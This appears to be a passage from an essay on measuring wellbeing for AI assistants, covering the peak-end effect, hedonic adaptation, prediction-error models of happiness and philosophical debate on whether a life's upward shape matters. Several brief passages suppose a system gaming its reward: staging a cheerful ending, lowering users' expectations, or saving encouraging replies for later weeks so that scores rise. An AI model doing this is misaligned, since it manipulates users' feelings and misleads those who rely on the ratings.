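Some recent work supports the peak-end effect but contradicts duration neglect, the claim that people ignore how long an experience lasts. Li and Lapate, psychologists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, showed 60 students sequences of four to seven film clips online. Each sequence mixed pleasant and unpleasant clips and lasted 6 to 32 seconds. After each one, the students rated how it had made them feel overall. The worst and last moments had extra influence on the ratings, but the students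 also took into account how long the pleasant and unpleasant clips had lasted. Students who misremembered those durations gave ratings further from what they had felt.

The results may disagree because the cold water was unpleasant throughout, so a longer trial just contained more of the same, while these sequences mixed good and bad clips. The lengths of the clips determined whether a sequence was mostly good or mostly bad, which people may find easier to notice. Goldenberg and Schöne (2022), who ran nine studies on how people evaluate sequences of emotional expressions, also argue that a sequence's length matters, and that memory favours intense expressions in general, not only the most intense one.

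Li and Lapate found that the last moments had more influence in longer sequences. If the same were true of conversations, the ending would affect the rating of an hour-long session more than that of a two-minute one. But their longest sequence lasted about half a minute, and watching clips is passive. Someone using an assistant usually wants to get something done and often finds out at the end of the session whether it worked, so a good last moment may deserve its extra weight.

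Software designers already apply the peak-end rule. A columnist at UX Tigers, a usability site, offers guidelines based on it, starting with finding the current peak and end of a user's visit. The columnist also warns that the rule concerns the memory of a single episode. A product that annoys people every day keeps giving them new bad memories, and a pleasant last screen won't make up for all of them.

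### What a rating at the end of a session measures

Suppose a man uses an assistant twice to dispute a phone bill, and every five minutes he rates how he feels on a scale from −5 to 5. In the first session, the assistant quickly drafts a good letter, but the form for sending it is infuriating. In the second, the assistant misreads the bill for twenty minutes before getting it right. Both letters are equally successful. The peak-end score in the table averages his most intense rating and his last one.

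| Session | Felt scores | Sum | Average | Peak-end score | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2, 2, −3 | 1 | 0.3 | −3 | −5 |
| Long | −1, −3, −3, −2, 1 | −8 | −1.6 | −1 | +2 |

The long session wasted ten more minutes and felt much worse, but it has the better peak-end score. It also has the better net change, partly because it started badly. The man might not follow the peak-end rule exactly, since the average usually predicts ratings about as well as the peak and end do. But even partial reliance on the peak and end can hide a large difference in how two sessions felt. If he gave the average and the peak-end score equal weight, he would rate the short session −1.33 and the long one −1.30.

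If the company asks him "How was this session?", it learns about his remembered wellbeing. His answer will usually reflect the session's average fairly well, with some extra weight on the best or worst moment and the final moment. The answer may also help predict whether he comes back. Among the colonoscopy patients, 45% of those who ranked the procedure as the worst of the eight experiences returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the best. But he could give the same answer after a session that improved and one that got worse, so the company can't use it to measure change.

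Asked only at the end, "How do you feel now?" measures only his final level, and a system trained on it could do well by staging a cheerful ending. Asking it at the start as well would give the net change over the session, which is how the emotional part of the reward in *EmoLLM* worked. Neither question covers what happens after he closes the window, including whether he gets his money back.

A company that wants to know how people felt during a session could ask them while it is happening, though this might annoy them. It could also reword the final question. Scharbert and colleagues' results suggest that asking people to estimate how they felt on average would reduce the influence of the last moment, at least for happiness. They found a different pattern for anxiety, stress and energy, so a wording that works for one feeling may not work for another.

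## Do feelings track change, and how far do people adapt?

People's ratings of an experience afterward track its average better than its trend. But according to several theories of emotion, feelings respond to change while it is happening and fade once it stops. If so, a system that kept someone's circumstances good would slowly lose its effect on how they feel. However, the theories differ on what kind of change matters, and surveys that follow people for years show that they adapt to some events far more than to others.

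### Speed of improvement

Someone's satisfaction with an outcome could depend on its current level (its position), on the distance between that level and a reference point (its displacement), or on how fast it is changing (its velocity). Suppose two patients recovering from an operation both rise from 4 to 7 on a ten-point scale of mobility, one in a month and the other in six. They end at the same position with the same displacement, but the first patient's velocity is 3 points a month and the second's is half a point a month.

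In *Velocity Relation*, Hsee and Abelson (1991) proposed that people are more satisfied when an outcome improves faster. Two studies supported this, one using questionnaires and the other showing outcomes on a computer screen. Both used hypothetical outcomes, so participants may have been reporting how they thought they would feel.

*The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction*, another questionnaire study, found that velocity mattered more relative to position under three conditions: when the question described the outcome as a change, when people do the activity for its own sake, and when the person controlled the outcome. The first condition is a concern for anyone who plans to measure satisfaction, because an app that tells its users "you're up two points this month" may make them care more about the two points than they otherwise would.

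The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier propose that feelings signal whether people are progressing toward a goal fast enough, much as a car's cruise control compares the actual speed with a set speed. People feel bad when progress is too slow, which prompts them to try harder. If progress is faster than it needs to be, they feel good and can ease off or turn to something else. For example, a student who reads 30 pages a day feels good if they planned to read 20 and bad if they planned to read 40. If they planned to read 30, they feel nothing in particular, even though they get closer to the end of the book every day.

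In *On the mechanics of goal striving*, Thürmer, Scheier and Carver tested parts of this account. In their first experiment, positive feedback improved people's feelings. Their second showed that feelings played a causal role in people both easing off and shifting effort to another goal. If good feelings usually work this way, they partly undo themselves, because people who feel good about their progress then slow down.

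*Moving Beyond Discrepancies* (2009) also reports two studies in which the rate of progress helped predict satisfaction and motivation, beyond the effect of the distance left to the goal. But people may like fast progress mainly for what it brings. In *The Impact of Goal Progress Velocity on Affect*, Phan and Beck (2020) gave people two simulated work tasks that they were practically certain to finish (147 people in one study and 179 in another). Those who progressed quickly on the first task expected more time for the second. The expected extra time predicted happiness only when people thought the second task would be enjoyable (in the first study) or would pay (in the second).

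### Better than expected

A third theory is that feelings depend on how outcomes compare with expectations. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, gave 26 people £20 each and had them choose 150 times between a guaranteed sum and a gamble. After every two or three choices, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment, from 0 to 100. Their money grew to £28.51 on average, but their happiness went from 60 to 54, a drop that could be due to chance.

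Ratings moved a lot in between, and Rutledge and colleagues fitted this equation to them:

Happiness(t) = w_0 + w_1 Σγ^(t−j) CR_j + w_2 Σγ^(t−j) EV_j + w_3 Σγ^(t−j) RPE_j

Each sum runs over all trials j up to the current trial t. CR_j is the certain reward, if the person chose it. EV_j is the expected value (average payout) of the gamble, if they chose that instead. RPE_j is the reward prediction error, the actual payout minus the expected value. The weights w_1 to w_3 set how much each of these matters, and w_0 is a constant. The forgetting factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes older trials count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials earlier had 8% of the effect of a pound won just now.

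All three weights were positive on average, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected values. The equation explained 47% of the variation in a typical person's ratings. Rutledge and colleagues then put a shorter version of the task in a phone app, where 18,420 people played it, and found the same pattern of weights. Players' earnings rose over the game, but their happiness again did not.

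An independent team repeated the laboratory task with 50 people and euros. Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, report average weights that make the equation easier to read. On a 100-point scale, the constant was 60, and each euro was worth 14 points as a certain reward, 6 as expected value and 15 as prediction error. Suppose someone wins 40 cents from a gamble that pays nothing or 40 cents. The expected value is 20 cents and the prediction error is +20 cents, so happiness rises by 1.2 + 3 = 4.2 points. If the gamble pays 40 or 80 cents and the person gets the same 40 cents, the expected value is 60 cents and the error is −20 cents, so happiness rises by 3.6 − 3 = 0.6 points. (The equation also implies that lowering people's expectations would please them, which is a danger for any system trained on such feelings.)

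Rutledge and colleagues conclude that momentary happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected, not how well they are going. The first claim seems right, but the second is too strong. In these tasks, the level is the money a person has accumulated, and happiness depended little on it. But happiness did respond to the rewards that kept arriving, including guaranteed ones. In ordinary life, a good level of wellbeing usually consists of things that keep arriving, such as meals, conversations and nights without pain.

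Vanhasbroeck and colleagues confirmed the equation's weights but not that it outperforms rival models. It was the best of nine models for only 26% of their participants, and a model that used payouts and ignored expectations was best for another 20%. They also warn that the equation may not apply outside gambling tasks, since few decisions in life offer a certain outcome. Much of the happiness it predicts comes from its constant. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* treats this constant as a person's baseline happiness, and recent wins and losses don't explain why one person's baseline is higher than another's.

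People may also respond to what they learn rather than what they get. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. Each car's prize was displayed and changed at random, so players only had to learn which car was more likely to win. When the odds were stable, average happiness was 64 after a win and 35 after a loss. Surprise about winning explained the ratings better than surprise about the amount won. A win counts as a surprise of 0.7 if the car seemed to have a 30% chance and 0.2 if it seemed to have an 80% chance, whatever the prizes.

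But surprise isn't pleasant in itself. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* notes that in perception tasks, where no reward is at stake, people feel better when their predictions succeed. Dercon et al. (2025) build on the gambling model in work on mental ill-health.

### Happiness as prediction error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define the happiness of a learning system, or agent, solely as its prediction error. They leave aside whether such a system feels anything. One reason they don't equate happiness with reward is that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which actions are best for the agent.

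In their definition, an agent's happiness is r + δV_new − V_old, where r is the reward just received, V_old is the agent's earlier estimate of all its future reward, V_new is its estimate afterwards, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, with δ = 0.5. Its estimate is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so its happiness is 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 0. If the reward then triples permanently and the agent immediately raises its estimate to 6, its happiness is 3 + 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 4. At the next step its happiness is 3 + 0.5 × 6 − 6 = 0, and it stays at 0 for as long as the reward stays at 3.

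The definition counts news about the future as well as present rewards. In one of Daswani and Leike's examples, Mary gets a free drink on a plane and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but her prospects are much worse, so she is unhappy. In another, Alice joins a drug trial and feels more pleasure with every dose. She infers from the pleasure that she is getting the real drug, which will harm her later, so her rising rewards make her unhappy.

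Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. It still has good and bad luck, but they cancel out on average. Such an agent has adapted completely, even to improvement. If it knows that its reward will rise by 1 at every step, its estimate already includes the rise, so the rise makes it no happier.

Daswani and Leike tested whether their definition fits people, using 17,658 players from the phone experiment. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with reported happiness, compared with 0.60 for the equation of Rutledge and colleagues and 0.59 for a model that used only recent rewards. Daswani and Leike call the test inconclusive because players expected to win almost nothing on average, so rewards and surprises were nearly the same. A better test is whether people's happiness returns to its earlier level after a lasting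 change in their lives.

### How far people adapt

The most famous evidence that feelings track change is a study of lottery winners by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978). They interviewed 22 people who had won at least $50,000 in the Illinois lottery, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22 people from the same area as the winners. On a scale from 0 to 5, present happiness averaged 4.00 among the winners, 3.82 in the comparison group and 2.96 in the paralysed group. The winners also took less pleasure than the comparison group in everyday things such as talking with a friend or eating breakfast.

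The paralysed group was clearly less happy than the others, though people often retell this study as proof that neither a fortune nor a catastrophe changes happiness for long. The result for the winners is also weak, because a study with 22 people in each group is more likely to miss a real difference of half a standard deviation than to detect it. Nobody had measured these people's happiness before the event, so the study couldn't show that anyone had returned to an earlier level.

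Later researchers used panel studies, which question the same people every year and so can compare their wellbeing before and after an event. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003) followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years. On average, people who married became slightly more satisfied with their lives, then returned to their earlier level within about two years. But people varied widely, and those who reacted most strongly to marrying were often still far from their starting point years later.

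In 2004, the same team found a different pattern for unemployment. Satisfaction fell sharply and then partly recovered, but on average it did not return to its old level even after people found new jobs. In a 2008 analysis of 20 years of German data, Clark, Diener and colleagues could not rule out complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood or the birth of a child, but they found little sign that men adapt to staying unemployed. They also found that satisfaction often began to change before the event. If couples are already happier in the year before their wedding, a researcher who uses that year as the baseline will underestimate how much marriage raised their satisfaction.

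People adapt least to disability. Lucas (2007) tracked the life satisfaction of 679 people in a German panel and 272 in a British one before and after they became disabled. Their satisfaction dropped by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little in the following years.

How far people adapt also depends on whether researchers ask about feelings or about life as a whole. Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012) combined 188 publications covering 65,911 people and found that most events had stronger and more consistent effects on life satisfaction than on feelings. Kettlewell and colleagues (2020) compared 18 kinds of event in an Australian panel. Good events stopped affecting feelings within two years, but financial gains and retirement continued to raise life satisfaction. Separation, illness or injury, and large financial losses lowered both feelings and life satisfaction, and people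 did not adapt to these events.

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) corrected earlier findings about lottery winners with a much larger study. They surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared winners with similar players who had won less or nothing. Large prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade, with no sign of fading, but had smaller effects on happiness and mental health.

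People therefore don't always return to a baseline, at least in life satisfaction, and Daswani and Leike's agent, which adapts completely, is a poor model of a person who loses a job or the use of their legs. A return to baseline is better supported for pleasant feelings after good events, though some of that apparent adaptation could come from people changing how they use the rating scale. But people do seem to expect less adaptation than occurs. *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* cites research showing that they overestimate how strongly and for how long future events will affect their feelings.

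### What adaptation is good for

If adaptation makes people less happy, it is puzzling that they adapt at all. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, looked for an explanation by simulating agents that search a small grid for food. An agent earns one point of objective reward for each step it spends on the food square. It learns from a subjective reward, which can combine three things: the objective reward, the objective reward minus what the agent expected from that action (habituation), and the objective reward minus a fixed aspiration level (comparison). Dubey and colleagues searched for the mix that earned the most objective reward over an agent's lifetime. The table gives the average objective reward of the best agent of each type on a grid of 49 squares.

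| What the agent learns from | Food stays put | Agent moved to a random square after each find | Food moves every 1,250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | 1,322 | 383 | 840 |
| Habituation | 1,447 | 385 | 1,483 |
| Comparison | 2,097 | 772 | 2,669 |
| Habituation and comparison | 2,067 | 757 | 2,846 |

Comparison helps because it makes the agent dissatisfied with every empty square. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 receives −0.95 on an empty square and lowers the value it assigns to that square. Squares it hasn't visited still have a value of zero, so it explores them. The agent that learns only from food assigns new and old empty squares the same value, so it wanders until it finds the food by chance.

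Habituation helps when the world changes. In a simple version with four squares, the value of the food square settles at 100 for the agent that learns only from food, at 5 for the comparing agent, and at about 1 for the agent that both compares and habituates. When the food moves, the first agent takes a long time to unlearn the high value of the old square, while the third unlearns its much lower value almost immediately.

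Dubey and colleagues treat subjective reward as the agent's happiness, which they admit is simplistic. On that assumption, the agents that gathered the most food were usually somewhat unhappy. In one simulation, the agent chose among ten options whose payoffs drifted continually for 5,000 steps. The most successful agent's aspiration level started at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 at every step, to about 26.5. This agent collected 34,609 points, compared with 32,220 for one that didn't compare its payoffs with an aspiration level. But it earned only about 7 points a step while its aspiration level averaged 14, and it became more and more dissatisfied as that level rose.

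Comparison can also reduce happiness without any benefit. When the ten options were all nearly as good as one another, the comparing agents earned no more than the others and were less happy throughout. On a larger grid, where food was harder to find, an aspiration level that stayed too high led agents to take needlessly long routes to the food. Lowering it by 10% halfway through their lives fixed this. Dubey and colleagues suggest that people might need high aspirations to get out of a bad situation and should then curb them once things are good. However, the simulated agents could not set their own aspirations and lived in very simple worlds, so the results do not establish that this holds for people.

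### Does only improvement make people feel better?

As people adapt, a circumstance such as a higher salary has less effect on W_t. It doesn't follow that wellbeing itself must fade, or that a system can raise felt wellbeing only by making life better and better. A system that adds up levels of felt wellbeing already takes adaptation into account. Suppose a new television raises someone's wellbeing by 1 point in the first week, 0.9 in the second and so on down to 0.1 in the tenth, a total of 5.5. Fixing a draughty bedroom raises it by 0.2 points a week and never fades. The repair's total overtakes the television's in week 28. A system that adds up levels over a year would recommend the repair, while one that rewarded the change after a week would recommend the television.

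Continued improvement could not keep lifting people's feelings for long, even if the theories that feelings track change were completely right. The rate-of-progress account implies that people get no lift from improving at the speed they expect, and the prediction-error account implies that they get none from improvement they have foreseen. Suppose a woman expects each week's change to repeat the last one. If her circumstances score 5, 6, 7 and 8 over four weeks, she is pleasantly surprised by one point in the second week and not at all after that. To surprise her by one point every week, the scores would have to be 5, 6, 8 and 11, which exceeds a ten-point scale in the fourth week.

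People may not need their lives to improve to feel good if good things keep happening to them. A pleasant dinner with friends, for example, can be worth having without being better than last week's. Under the weights that Vanhasbroeck and colleagues found, a guaranteed 10 cents on every trial would eventually raise happiness by about 7 points and keep it there, because new rewards replace the ones the person forgets. That calculation probably overstates the effect, since the amounts offered varied and a good offer may itself have been a pleasant surprise.

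The opposite conclusion is that improvement cannot go on for ever, so a system should aim for lasting levels of wellbeing and for goods to which people adapt slowly. This limit holds on any scale with a maximum, since someone at 9 out of 10 can gain at most one more point. On slow adaptation, the panel studies identify several lasting harms, such as unemployment, disability and financial loss, but few lasting sources of pleasant feelings. They support a system that helps people keep their jobs and health more clearly than one that tries to find them lasting sources of pleasure.

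How much adaptation matters depends on what wellbeing is. A hedonist should care that the Swedish lottery winners' happiness rose less than their life satisfaction. A desire theorist can reply that a man who has got used to being unable to walk may still want to walk, and that this unmet desire makes him worse off even on days when he feels fine.

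## Does an upward path make a life better in itself?

Experiments can show that people like rising sequences, but not that a rise is good for the person who has it. Philosophers usually approach that question through two imaginary lives from Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991). One begins with a deprived childhood, a troubled youth and setbacks in early adulthood, followed by success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by a disastrous midlife and a miserable old age. Every moment in one life has an equally good or bad counterpart in the other, so the totals are the same. Velleman thinks most people would still consider the first life better for the person living it, not just a better story.

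That judgment conflicts with the additive view, on which lifetime wellbeing (how well a whole life goes for the person who lives it) is the sum of the person's wellbeing at each moment. A sum doesn't depend on order, so on this view the two lives are equally good. The judgment supports the shape-of-a-life hypothesis. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life’s Shape*, states this hypothesis cautiously, claiming that order can make a difference but not that upward must be the better direction.

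Larry Temkin, whom Dorsey quotes, gives a numerical example of the conflict. A life with five twenty-year stages at levels 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 totals 250, and so does the same life in reverse. If the falling life ended at 12 instead of 10, it would total 252 and be the better life on the additive view. Anyone who still prefers the rising life gives some weight to direction, but that weight may not need to be large. In the formula that adds b points for every point of net change, a b of 0.013 is enough to rank the rising life higher.

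Velleman also argues from the way we read biographies. If wellbeing adds up over a life, fifteen happy years at the start raise the lowest total the life can reach, and fifteen miserable years lower the highest. But nobody finishes the chapters on a subject's childhood thinking that those years have limited how well the life could turn out. This argument seems weaker than the comparison of the two lives. With sixty-five years still to come, the limits are so far from any likely total that a reader has no reason to think about them.

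### Hardship that leads somewhere

Perhaps good things count for more just because they come late. Michael Slote proposed something like this, comparing a politician who wins high office after years of obscurity with one who wins the same office young and then loses it for good. Velleman doubts that timing alone matters. Suppose a politician who knows nothing else about their life must choose between ten successful years in their thirties and ten in their fifties. Velleman suspects that they would be indifferent. They would start to care if they learned that the later decade completed a slow rise, while the earlier one came just before a sudden decline.

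For Velleman, an upward path alone is not enough to make a life better. The politician's years of struggle could end in an election victory or in a lottery win and early retirement, with the same level of wellbeing at every moment. Both lives would then improve at the same rate, but the election victory would reward the struggle, while the lottery win would make it unnecessary. Velleman concludes that an event's contribution to a life depends on its meaning, which comes from its place in the person's story.

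Learning from misfortune works the same way. After a tragedy, someone might learn a lesson from what happened or an equally valuable one from an encyclopedia. If wellbeing simply added up, the source of the lesson wouldn't matter. Velleman thinks it does matter, because a lesson drawn from the tragedy redeems it by keeping it from being a total loss, while a lesson from an encyclopedia only offsets it.

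Velleman's other main example is a marriage that is unhappy for ten years. In the first version it ends in divorce and a happy second marriage, and in the second the couple become happy together. The person is equally well off at every moment in both versions, but can look back on the ten years as a dead loss in the first and as the foundation of their happiness in the second. A desire theorist might say the second version is better only because it fulfils a ten-year-old wish to make the marriage work. Velleman replies by adding to the example an equally strong wish, never acted on, to start again with someone else. Each ending now fulfils one old wish and frustrates the other, and Velleman still prefers the one that rewards the person's effort. Not everyone will agree, since leaving a bad marriage also takes effort and can make a good story.

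If Velleman is right about meaning, no formula based only on a person's levels of wellbeing and the order they come in can give the value of their life. The politician who wins the election and the one who wins the lottery have the same levels, W_1 to W_T, so the sum plus a bonus would score them equally, as would Loewenstein and Prelec's formula for improvement and even spreading. Velleman adds that there may be some bad turns in a life that no amount of earlier happiness could make up for.

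People live from moment to moment as well as over a lifetime, and Velleman holds that what is good for someone now is good for them whatever it adds to their life as a whole. The story of a life therefore doesn't always come first, and an assistant that followed Velleman would have a reason to relieve someone's bad afternoon even if it would never matter to their life story.

### Gains and losses as such

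Joshua Glasgow has a simpler explanation, which Dorsey quotes: "It is bad to be worse off than you used to be." If Dora loses someone she loves, the loss and her grief are bad for her. Glasgow thinks the large drop in her wellbeing is also bad for her in itself. He thinks gains are good in the same way. Someone whose wellbeing rises from 5 on Tuesday to 10 on Wednesday benefits by more than five points, because the improvement has a value of its own. Frances Kamm also thinks that a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same amount of redemption.

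A developer who wanted to reward net change as good in itself would need a view like Glasgow's. Some of its best support comes from lives too short to have much of a story. Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, considers children who will die very young from illness. It seems better for such a child to go from bad times to good ones than the reverse. Velleman's explanation doesn't cover this case, because the child has no long-term projects and no chance to redeem anything.

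Hersch and Weltman (2024), in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, object that missing out on wellbeing is as regrettable as losing it. They use Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who is born old and grows younger. Suppose a Button who ages normally has wellbeing levels of 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 from infancy to old age, and one who ages backwards has the same levels in reverse. The backwards Button loses 18 points over his life, but the normal Button misses out on the same amount at the start of his, when he is at 2 instead of 20.

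This symmetry won't persuade everyone. Most people would feel sorrier for a singer who lost their voice than for someone who never could sing. But much of that sympathy is for the singer's grief, which already lowers their level of wellbeing. The example supports Glasgow only if the loss is still worse after we count the grief.

### Slope as a sign of something else

In one example, Dorsey compares O. J. Simpson with an invented counterpart, J. O. Nospmis. Simpson was an American football star whose reputation collapsed after a murder trial that ended in acquittal, and he later went to prison. Nospmis goes from gang violence and prison to fame as a basketball coach. Dorsey thinks Nospmis's life has something good that Simpson's lacks, and considers five explanations.

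| Explanation | What makes the rising life better | Dorsey's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Decline causes further harm, such as unhappiness about what one has lost | Simpson's decline seems bad even if it never troubles him |
| Pro-attitude | People want their lives to rise | The decline seems bad even for someone with no wish about the shape of their life |
| Later-is-better (Slote) | The same good counts for more when it comes later | It would make some trivial differences in timing matter |
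| Intrinsic (Glasgow, Kamm) | A gain is good in itself and a loss is bad | It would make a rise valuable whatever is rising |
| Relational (Velleman, Dorsey) | Events in a rising life are often connected in valuable ways, such as effort and success | None: Dorsey accepts this one |

On the relational explanation, an upward slope is usually a sign that someone's long-term projects succeeded, and the life is better because of that success, not the slope itself. Dorsey supports this with cases in which success doesn't depend on an upward slope. For example, Jack McKeon won baseball's World Series as a manager in his seventies, while the football player John Riggins peaked at 33 and then had a quieter career in broadcasting. Both had excellent careers, and Dorsey sees no reason to prefer McKeon's life just because its high point came later.

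Dorsey also describes two weekends. On the "lost weekend", Friday night is great, but the hangover ruins Saturday and most of Sunday. On the "found weekend", the hangover comes first and Sunday is great. If we score the days 9, 2, 4 and 2, 4, 9, both weekends total 15, but the net change is −5 for the lost weekend and +7 for the found one. Dorsey finds them equally good. Glasgow accepts that the found weekend is better. Fletcher reports that Glasgow and another philosopher, Antti Kauppinen, think a rising year can be preferable to a falling one. The museum visitors who planned to see the irritating aunt first would probably choose the found weekend too, though perhaps only to get the hangover over with.

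Philosophers disagree about whether shape matters over short periods, and Velleman's two lives can't settle the question. The lives differ in how childhood hardship relates to adult success, a relationship with no obvious equivalent in a week of mood scores. A developer who cited them in support of rewarding weekly improvement would also need to argue that improvement has the same value over a week. Glasgow offers such an argument, since on that account a gain has value however long it takes. The relational explanation applies only if something worthwhile began and succeeded within the week.

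### A climb that someone else arranges

Dorsey's most useful case for thinking about AI is a machine that stimulates pleasure. Two people spend their whole lives attached to one. The software starts the first person at a neutral level and raises the pleasure slightly twice a year. It starts the second person high and lowers the pleasure at the same rate, so both get the same total. Dorsey can't see how the order could matter to people whose lives contain nothing but bare sensation. Velleman makes a similar exception for someone kept semiconscious and inactive from birth to death, whose life he thinks would be exactly as good as the sum of its moments.

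Fletcher is less sure, because lives on a pleasure machine are so strange that they may distort our judgment, and because these two contain no pain. Fletcher thinks that a life on the machine that ended in pain would be worse than one that began with equal pain. Anyone who agrees has some reason to think that order can matter without achievement, although the example supports the value of a good ending at least as well as the value of a rise.

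Suppose two people's weekly wellbeing scores both climb from 4 to 7 over three months. One person repaired a friendship after a quarrel, with some advice from an assistant. The other did nothing new, but the assistant saved its most encouraging replies for the later weeks. If Glasgow is right, both climbs add value beyond the levels themselves. On the relational explanation, only the first does, because the second is like the programmed curve on the machine. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell the two cases apart.

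Withholding encouragement is an obvious trick, but honest help raises a similar problem. An assistant that wrote a student's whole dissertation could produce the same relief at the end as one that taught the student to write it. In Velleman's terms, though, the ghostwritten dissertation would be closer to a lottery win than to an election victory. A student who learned to write it might have a worse year, with flat or falling weekly scores, and still end up with the achievement that makes such years worthwhile. A system that followed the relational explanation would therefore support people's projects and look for evidence of how those were going. It would have no reason to prefer rising scores to falling ones if the projects behind them were the same.

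### Are the totals really equal?

Defenders of the additive view can also deny that the two lives give us any reason to value shape. Fred Feldman, a hedonist, offers a dilemma, which Hersch and Weltman summarize. If people notice the direction of their lives and it pleases or saddens them, those feelings belong in the totals, so the two lives don't have equal totals. If they don't notice it, the direction can hardly have affected how their lives went. This should convince a hedonist. But someone who thinks a friend's secret betrayal makes a person worse off already accepts that people can be harmed without noticing, and could say the same about decline.

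Velleman anticipated the suspicion that people who prefer the climbing life are imagining unequal levels, perhaps because they assume that the joys and miseries of adulthood are more intense than those of childhood. He answers that, if asked for their reasons, these people would be unlikely to mention such a difference. They would say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. But people's explanations of their own preferences are weak evidence about where those preferences come from. Like Frederick and Loewenstein's respondents, readers of philosophy may be imagining that the trend continues.

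Hersch and Weltman argue that the climb is attractive because of sensible attitudes that place no value on its shape. At every point in his life, the Button who ages normally has better years ahead of him and worse ones behind him, and it makes sense to want both. But other shapes can satisfy these wishes. If the backwards Button's life began to improve halfway through, forming a V, he would have good reason to welcome the change because of the years to come, without caring about the shape.

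Their explanation is convincing because most of us think about lives while in the middle of one, when we can still change the future but not the past. It removes a reason to believe that slope has value, but it doesn't prove that slope has none. Someone who has thought carefully about both Buttons from the outside and still prefers the one who ages normally can reasonably keep that view.

### Is a climb worth a lower total?

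Velleman's example makes the climb free, since neither life contains less wellbeing than the other. In practice a better shape may have a price. Fletcher describes three people who pay it, or might be glad to have paid it:

- someone with no memory of the first half of their life hires an investigator, who calls with the "good news" that it was horrible, so their life has an upward shape;
- parents who can't influence their child's adult life move to Underwhelming Town to make the childhood a little worse and the life a climb;
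- a young adult leaves parties early and reads slightly less enjoyable books so that the second half of life will be an improvement.

Fletcher thinks none of them has any reason to want the worse beginning, not even one outweighed by the lost wellbeing. Hersch and Weltman give a similar case, in which a genie offers to turn your past five years of suffering into five years of happiness. It would be strange to refuse in order to preserve your life's upward path.

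These cases count strongly against a large bonus for direction. They are less decisive against a small one, because in each case the better shape comes with a lower total. Glasgow suggests that the value of a slope may always be smaller than the difference between its first and last levels. That keeps b below one in the formula with a bonus, so lowering only the starting level always removes more value than it adds. Fletcher calls this kind of reply ad hoc, since it would be a striking coincidence if shape mattered but never enough to outweigh any reduction in wellbeing.

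That complaint seems too strong. With b at 0.5, taking a point from the start lowers the total by one point and raises the bonus by only half a point, so it never improves the overall score. But the bonus can still decide other choices. The sequence 6, 8, 9 has a total of 23 and a bonus of 1.5, so it scores 24.5 and beats 8, 8, 8, which scores 24. A person might or might not want to give up a point of wellbeing for that climb. The earlier example of the two lives doesn't help answer this, because nobody in it gives anything up.

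Fletcher's own proposal avoids the problem by giving no weight to slope. The climbing life ends well and the falling life ends badly, so we may prefer the climbing life for its ending. On this view, a person's level of wellbeing at the end of life counts for more than their level at any other point. Suppose one vet gives a dog a painful vaccination halfway through its life and later puts it down painlessly, while another vaccinates painlessly but puts the dog down painfully. Fletcher thinks an owner should prefer the painless death even if the amount of pain is the same. Because only the final level gets extra weight, a worse beginning doesn't make a life better.

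Fletcher's view fits the finding that endings predict people's ratings better than trends do, but it does not support designing apps around good endings. The period that gets extra weight may be as short as a person's last hours, and Fletcher denies that the ends of shorter periods must matter in the same way. We care about the end of a novel without caring especially about the end of each chapter. Fletcher also accepts the uncomfortable implication that it can be better for a life to end a few days sooner than to continue with nothing but basic sensations, even if those days would be slightly good.

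### When does the benefit occur?

Velleman argues that if an upward path is good for someone, the benefit belongs to the life as a whole and not to any moment in it. Campbell (2015) rejects this kind of benefit in *When the Shape of a Life Matters*, distinguishing two senses of "the shape of a life". Campbell argues that shape in one sense can be good or bad for us at particular moments, while shape in the other can't be good or bad for us at all, so neither gives us a reason to believe in benefits that occur at no particular time.

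Dorsey also thinks that meaning can affect how well off a person is at a moment, and uses this to reconcile the value of a life's shape with adding up wellbeing across moments. Winning the Heisman Trophy, the top award in American college football, is better for a player who has worked towards it for years than for someone who walks into the ceremony and somehow wins, because what came before makes the moment itself better. Later events can also matter. According to Dorsey, Simpson's Heisman win was less good for him because it was the prelude to his downfall. If the level of wellbeing at each moment already reflects such connections, a sum of levels can take account of them.

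In *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, Brown doubts that Dorsey can rescue addition. Dorsey would have to show that connections between events affect a life only through its moments, and that later events can change how well off someone was earlier. Suppose an athlete wins the trophy, then a year later behaves so badly at a party that all their friends leave them. On Dorsey's account, the athlete may have been much less well off when they won than anyone could have known at the time. Brown finds this implausible. It would mean that no one could know how well off a person was at a given time until that person's life was over, and perhaps not even then.

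Brown also asks what we are counting when we say that the two lives have equal totals. Take a rising life with levels 2, 5, 8 and a falling one with 8, 5, 2. If these numbers leave out the value of earned success, we have to add it, and the rising life might become 3, 5, 9. Its total is then 17 rather than 15, which explains our preference without the shape-of-a-life hypothesis. If the numbers already include that value, the lives are equally good on the additive view, which contradicts our original judgment that the rising life is better. Dorsey could reply that the equal totals cover only what each moment contains apart from its connections to other moments. But then we have to assume Dorsey's theory to set up the example, so the example can't be independent evidence for it.

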